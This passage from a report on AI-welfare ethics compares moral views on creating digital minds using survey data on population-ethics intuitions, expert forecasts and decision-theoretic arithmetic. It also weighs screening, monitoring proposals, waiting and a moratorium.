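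On the hard views, there are again stakes to weigh. On the wide, hard view, if CAREFUL would create different minds, there is a reason of strength 800 to choose it over SCREENED. On totalism, there is a reason of strength 2,400 to choose SCREENED instead. We could weight these two numbers by credence, even though the wide, hard view gives neither option an overall score. If the views share a scale, SCREENED comes out ahead when credence in totalism is above 25% (own arithmetic). So we can include even a theory that only determines which options are permissible in an average, if we compare two options at a time. A view with higher stakes can then prevail even when our credence in it is below 50%.

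## How likely the views are and how AI minds would fare

Any rule for weighing moral views requires a credence in each view and estimates of how much happiness and suffering each option would produce. We stipulated both for the four options, but a real developer would have to work them out.

### How much weight people give to suffering

Philosophers defend most of these views partly by appealing to intuitions about cases, so if many people share the intuitions behind a view, that is some evidence for it. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants in the studies described here were Americans recruited online.

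In the first study, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some inhabitants constantly had experiences like falling in love, and the others constantly had experiences like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who instead divided each person's time between the two kinds of experience gave almost the same answer.

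Torture may be more intense than falling in love. In another study, 278 people were therefore told that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, and that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, as a totalist would.

People weighed happiness and suffering more evenly when asked about adding a single person. In one study, 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy or an extremely unhappy person to a world of a million neutral people, on a scale where 4 meant no change in value. The averages were 5.06 and 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. A second study, with 369 people, found the same symmetry for an empty world and for a world of ten billion. These participants evidently didn't accept the procreative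 asymmetry, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. Caviola and colleagues also cite work by the economist Spears in which only 15% of people thought that a possible child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision.

Unlike those questions, a pilot study described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* asked people whether they would create anyone. It asked 172 people what ratio of happy to unhappy lives would make them willing to push a button that creates a new world, and the average answer was about 100 to one.

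The table uses each answer as the multiple in a suffering-weighted view and shows which option that view would rank first. The arithmetic is this report's own.

| Question | Happy people needed per unhappy person | Best option at that multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a world of love and torture better than no world? | about 3 | CAREFUL |
| The same, with mild experiences of equal intensity | about 1.5 | SCREENED |
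| How good or bad is adding one person? | about 1, judging by the symmetrical ratings | SCREENED |
| Would you push a button to create a world? | about 100 | NONE |

The button question is closest to the developer's choice, and it produced by far the most cautious answer. That answer may reflect more than how people value the new world, because people are often reluctant to cause harm even when they think the result would be better. A few people asking for ratios of thousands to one can also raise the average.

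Probably none of these ratios works like a multiple. Another 356 people answered the question about the 1,000 inhabitants using a scale from −100 to +100. When the happy inhabitants were extremely happy and the unhappy ones only mildly unhappy, participants still wanted 62% to be happy. A totalist would accept about 9%, even if mild unhappiness meant −10. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants wanted 82%, while a totalist would want about 91% if mild happiness meant +10 (own arithmetic). Participants were stricter than totalists in the first case and more lenient in the second. They seem to have responded mostly to the proportion of happy people and adjusted only a little for intensity.

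Preferences also depended on population size. In a study of 789 people, participants preferred a population of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that most people would put preventing the worst futures ahead of creating very large happy ones. That may be right, but enthusiasm for larger populations fell almost as much when everyone in them was neutral, and several participants mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions had ruled it out. The imbalance between happy and unhappy populations still remained after the researchers controlled for how people felt about neutral ones.

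Results like these are more useful for questioning extreme confidence than for setting credences directly. If 37% of people weigh happiness and suffering equally, that doesn't give totalism a 37% chance of being true, just as a poll about a mathematical conjecture wouldn't give the probability that it is true. But someone 99% sure of the suffering-only view should wonder why most people think adding someone happy improves the world, and someone 99% sure of totalism should wonder why the average person wants a surplus of happiness over suffering even when the two are equally intense.

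Even this use of the evidence has limits. In one study, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at happiness level −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because average happiness was higher. Few people would defend that preference on reflection, and Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from such answers. David Reinstein, summarizing two evaluations that the Unjournal commissioned, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

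### Did evolution skew our intuitions?

Some totalists have an explanation for why suffering seems to matter more. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, we are comparing unequal examples when we weigh suffering against happiness. These totalists argue that if we could experience the most intense pleasures possible, we would see that they matter as much as the worst pains.

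This argument combines a claim about how intense human suffering is with a claim about how much a unit of suffering matters. The first claim could be true without undermining anyone's moral view, since a totalist also thinks more intense suffering counts for more. To debunk the extra weight people give suffering, the argument has to show that they do so only because they are imagining suffering and happiness of unequal intensity.

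The experiments partly support this. For mild happiness and mild suffering, participants required about 1.8 happy people per unhappy person when they hadn't been told that the intensities were equal, and about 1.6 when they had (own arithmetic). A difference in perceived intensity therefore explains some of the extra weight given to suffering, but not most of it, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies. For extreme experiences the ratio was about 2.6, and unequal intensities could explain more of the extra weight. Caviola and colleagues add that evolution might also have shaped how people value experiences of equal intensity, which would give the debunker a second argument.

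Magnus Vinding answers the argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He largely accepts that an animal loses more by dying than it gains from any single success. But he suggests that animals may be driven to seek food or mates by the discomfort of wanting them. If so, there is no positive state beyond contentment to compare with suffering, and it makes little sense to ask whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain.

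In his main reply, he grants that the two are equally intense but denies that this makes them equally important. He argues that if nobody exists to need bliss, its absence is no problem for anyone, however intense it would have been. This seems right in that the suffering-only view never assumed that happiness is faint, so discovering more intense happiness wouldn't refute it. But the reply doesn't show that the view is true, and a totalist will say that the reply assumes what is in dispute.

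Vinding also cites people who have had intense pleasures and only mild pains and still believe in an asymmetry, including Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of unusual bliss. This is the right kind of evidence, but a handful of people who already write about the subject is a poor sample. Vinding describes biases on the other side too, such as Thomas Metzinger's "existence bias", a drive to go on living almost no matter what, which could make us too ready to believe that happiness can make up for suffering.

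The debunking argument is therefore a reason to shift some credence away from suffering-weighted views whose appeal comes from imagining torture beside ordinary pleasures, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the suffering-only view. Whether a shift in credence changes a person's choice depends on where they start. Under MEC, someone whose credence in totalism rose from 30% to 50% at the expense of the suffering-only view would switch from CAREFUL to SCREENED, while someone who went from 50% to 70% would choose SCREENED both before and after.

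For minds that didn't evolve, the argument matters more as a prediction that their pains need not be worse than their pleasures. Carl Shulman, in a 2012 essay that Vinding quotes, expected "by symmetry" that the most efficient ways of producing pleasure and pain would yield equal amounts per unit of energy. Even if that is true, it shows what is possible, not what companies will build. With equal efficiency, matching SCREENED's ratio of happiness to suffering would still require a developer to devote five-sixths of the energy spent on feelings to pleasure, and matching CAREFUL's would require about 96% (own arithmetic).

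Vinding also doubts that the imbalance would disappear. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help artificial minds compete, and someone might design minds to be as strongly motivated as possible. This argument depends on suffering being a better motivator than the alternatives available to a designer, and nobody knows whether it is.

### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* contains forecasts of how AI minds would fare. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research or policy and seven professional forecasters. Respondents rated the expected collective welfare of all digital minds existing ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). They assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning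 system created by 2040.

Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected welfare to be negative overall. The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4. Optimists expected companies to find that happier systems work or sell better, or expected the systems to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists pointed to monotonous work, a lack of legal protection, and designers who care about usefulness and ignore welfare.

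The survey doesn't support converting these answers into a ratio of happiness to suffering that could be compared with the 1/p that MEC requires. An answer of 5 could mean a ratio of 1.2 or of 20, because nobody defined how much welfare each point on the scale represents. The answers may also reflect respondents' moral views. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness could call a ratio of 2 negative, while a totalist would call it positive. One respondent reported believing that positive welfare doesn't exist, which would rule out every answer above neutral whatever the minds were like.

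If everyone who answered gave happiness and suffering equal weight, the survey suggests at most that four-fifths of them expected a ratio of happiness to suffering of about 1 or more. A ratio of 1 wouldn't be enough for someone evenly split between totalism and the suffering-only view, who needs a ratio of 2.

More recent work shows that experts are far from agreeing on how to measure AI welfare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, including the risk to AI welfare. The researchers left this risk out of their main severity chart because none of their ten categories of harm treated AI systems as things that could be harmed. They had told the experts to adapt the category for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty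 about the framing more than a judgement about how important the risk was.

### Could anyone build CAREFUL?

CAREFUL assumes that a developer can create minds with 25 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, and can know it. But many digital minds may not have a developer who designs them this way. The median respondent in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected only 37% of digital minds to come from people who meant to create them, though one large group expected almost none and another expected most or all.

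Screening is hard too, because finding out that a mind fares badly may require running it. Suppose the developer has to run the minds in UNSCREENED for a tenth of their lives to identify the 100 that fare badly, and then shuts those down. If their suffering is spread evenly over their lives, this adds 200 units of suffering to SCREENED and lowers its ratio from 5 to about 4.5 (own arithmetic). The median expert expected about 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment. But some experts thought most of the intense experiences might happen during training, in which case a test at the end of training would come too late.

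Bradley and Saad have proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP), which permits people to create an advanced digital system only if they can tell what the system experiences. Its creators would then monitor its internal states and prevent any that indicate suffering.

Access depends on whether the system is "functionally connected" to a normal human being. A system is connected in this sense if a series of small changes could turn a human brain into it while preserving the brain's detailed functional organization, the pattern of causes and effects that determines what the person can do. Nobody has to carry out the changes, but they must be possible under the laws of nature.

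The test relies on the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, which is meant to show that systems connected in this way have the same experiences. Suppose you are looking at a red apple while scientists replace your neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job, and that the all-silicon brain at the end would see green. Somewhere in the series there must be two nearby stages, differing in no more than a tenth of the brain, between which the experience changes noticeably. The scientists could then switch you back and forth between these stages. The apple would alternate between looking red and looking green, but because your brain's organization stayed the same, you would keep insisting that nothing had changed. It is very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss this, so the silicon brain must see red too.

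People who think consciousness depends on biology can reject the last step. They already believe that a silicon copy could behave exactly like a person without sharing that person's experiences, and they may accept that the person wouldn't notice the change. If silicon feels nothing, following AMP would be a fairly harmless mistake, since it would protect systems that don't need protecting. The mistake would be dangerous if silicon brains had experiences that differ from ours, so that a state that indicates contentment in a human accompanied misery in the copy.

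AMP also permits very little. It fits whole brain emulation, which copies a human brain in software, much better than machine learning, whose products might have no such connection to a human brain. Bradley and Saad acknowledge that it would forbid some modified minds that might be less prone to suffering than we are. If the evolutionary argument is right, this is awkward, because the minds whose experiences we could read would be copies of evolved ones, with our capacity for terrible pain, and we couldn't read the minds that might have escaped this inheritance. A developer using AMP to build CAREFUL would therefore depend heavily on monitoring. Preventing suffering also wouldn't ensure that the minds were happy or that their creators treated them fairly, as the example of Emma showed.

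### What waiting is worth

A developer who can't yet build CAREFUL, or doesn't know whether to want it, could wait. A mind created ten years from now may be as happy as one created now, but nobody can undo suffering that has already happened. This favours waiting if the developer will learn something that could change the decision.

Suppose the developer is evenly split between totalism and the suffering-only view and follows MEC. Building SCREENED now scores 2,700. If waiting would settle the moral question completely, the developer has a 50% chance of learning that SCREENED is worth 7,200 and building it, and a 50% chance of building nothing. Waiting therefore scores 3,600 on average, which is better than building now unless the delay reduces that value by more than a quarter, for example by leaving time for fewer minds.

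Moral arguments are rarely conclusive. The table compares this case with weaker moral evidence, and with a case in which the developer can build only UNSCREENED now but would have a reliable screening test later (own arithmetic).

| What the developer would learn | Best score now | Average score after waiting | Largest acceptable loss from delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An argument that moves credence in totalism to 60% or 40% | 2,700 | 2,700 | none |
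| An argument that moves it to 80% or 20% | 2,700 | 3,100 | 13% |
| Which view is true | 2,700 | 3,600 | 25% |
| How to screen out badly-off minds | 800 | 2,700 | 70% |

Settling the weakest argument is worth nothing because SCREENED is at least as good as the alternatives either way. Learning how to screen is worth the most in this example, and it appeals to both sides. Even a convinced totalist should wait for the test if the delay loses less than a quarter of SCREENED's value, because SCREENED is worth 7,200 to them and UNSCREENED is worth 5,400.

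If totalism is true, waiting for moral arguments loses value. A delay that reduces SCREENED's value by 5% loses 360 units. The argument in the second row also has a 20% chance of persuading the developer of the wrong view and leading them to build CAREFUL. That risk loses another 480 units on average, not counting any loss from delay.

How much would be lost by a delay depends on what comes after it. If people could keep creating minds at a steady rate for a million years, a 15-year pause would reduce the total by 0.0015%, which a totalist could easily accept in exchange for better screening. The expected loss from a 1% chance that the pause became permanent would be more than 600 times as large (own arithmetic).

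A delay also has to come at a time when people can use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. People could then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions, including some about digital beings, faster than institutions can deliberate. Later AI systems might help with the moral questions, but some decisions could come before that help is available. The paper recommends starting now on institutions for the rights of digital beings.

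### A moratorium until 2040

Caviola and Saad asked their experts whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether it could be enforced. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the 65 who answered gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 5.1. The most common answer was 6, and only eight people thought a moratorium would be bad. This fits the mildly optimistic welfare forecasts, since someone can expect digital minds to do fairly well and still think they would do better after more preparation.

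In *Futures with Digital Minds*, supporters of a moratorium said that it would allow time to design happier minds and build institutions, and that people would lose little in the short run because they could still use AI systems that aren't conscious. Opponents worried that computing power would accumulate during the pause, so that digital minds would arrive suddenly and in enormous numbers when it ended. Some feared that the pause would become permanent, which would matter most if happy minds are valuable.

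Other opponents thought a ban would prevent people from learning through small, low-stakes trials. Running ten minds of the UNSCREENED design would involve about 38 units of suffering. If the trial showed how to screen out the 100 badly-off minds in a full-sized project, it would prevent 2,000 units (own arithmetic). Someone with the suffering-only view could support the trial if the larger project would otherwise go ahead unscreened, but not if the trial led to a project that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

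A moratorium that only some countries or companies observed could also leave the creation of AI minds to the least careful developers. In the earlier example, the developer could settle the moral question by waiting. If a rival might build UNSCREENED in the meantime, replacing anything the developer would have made, waiting is better only if the chance of the rival doing so is below about 32% (own arithmetic).
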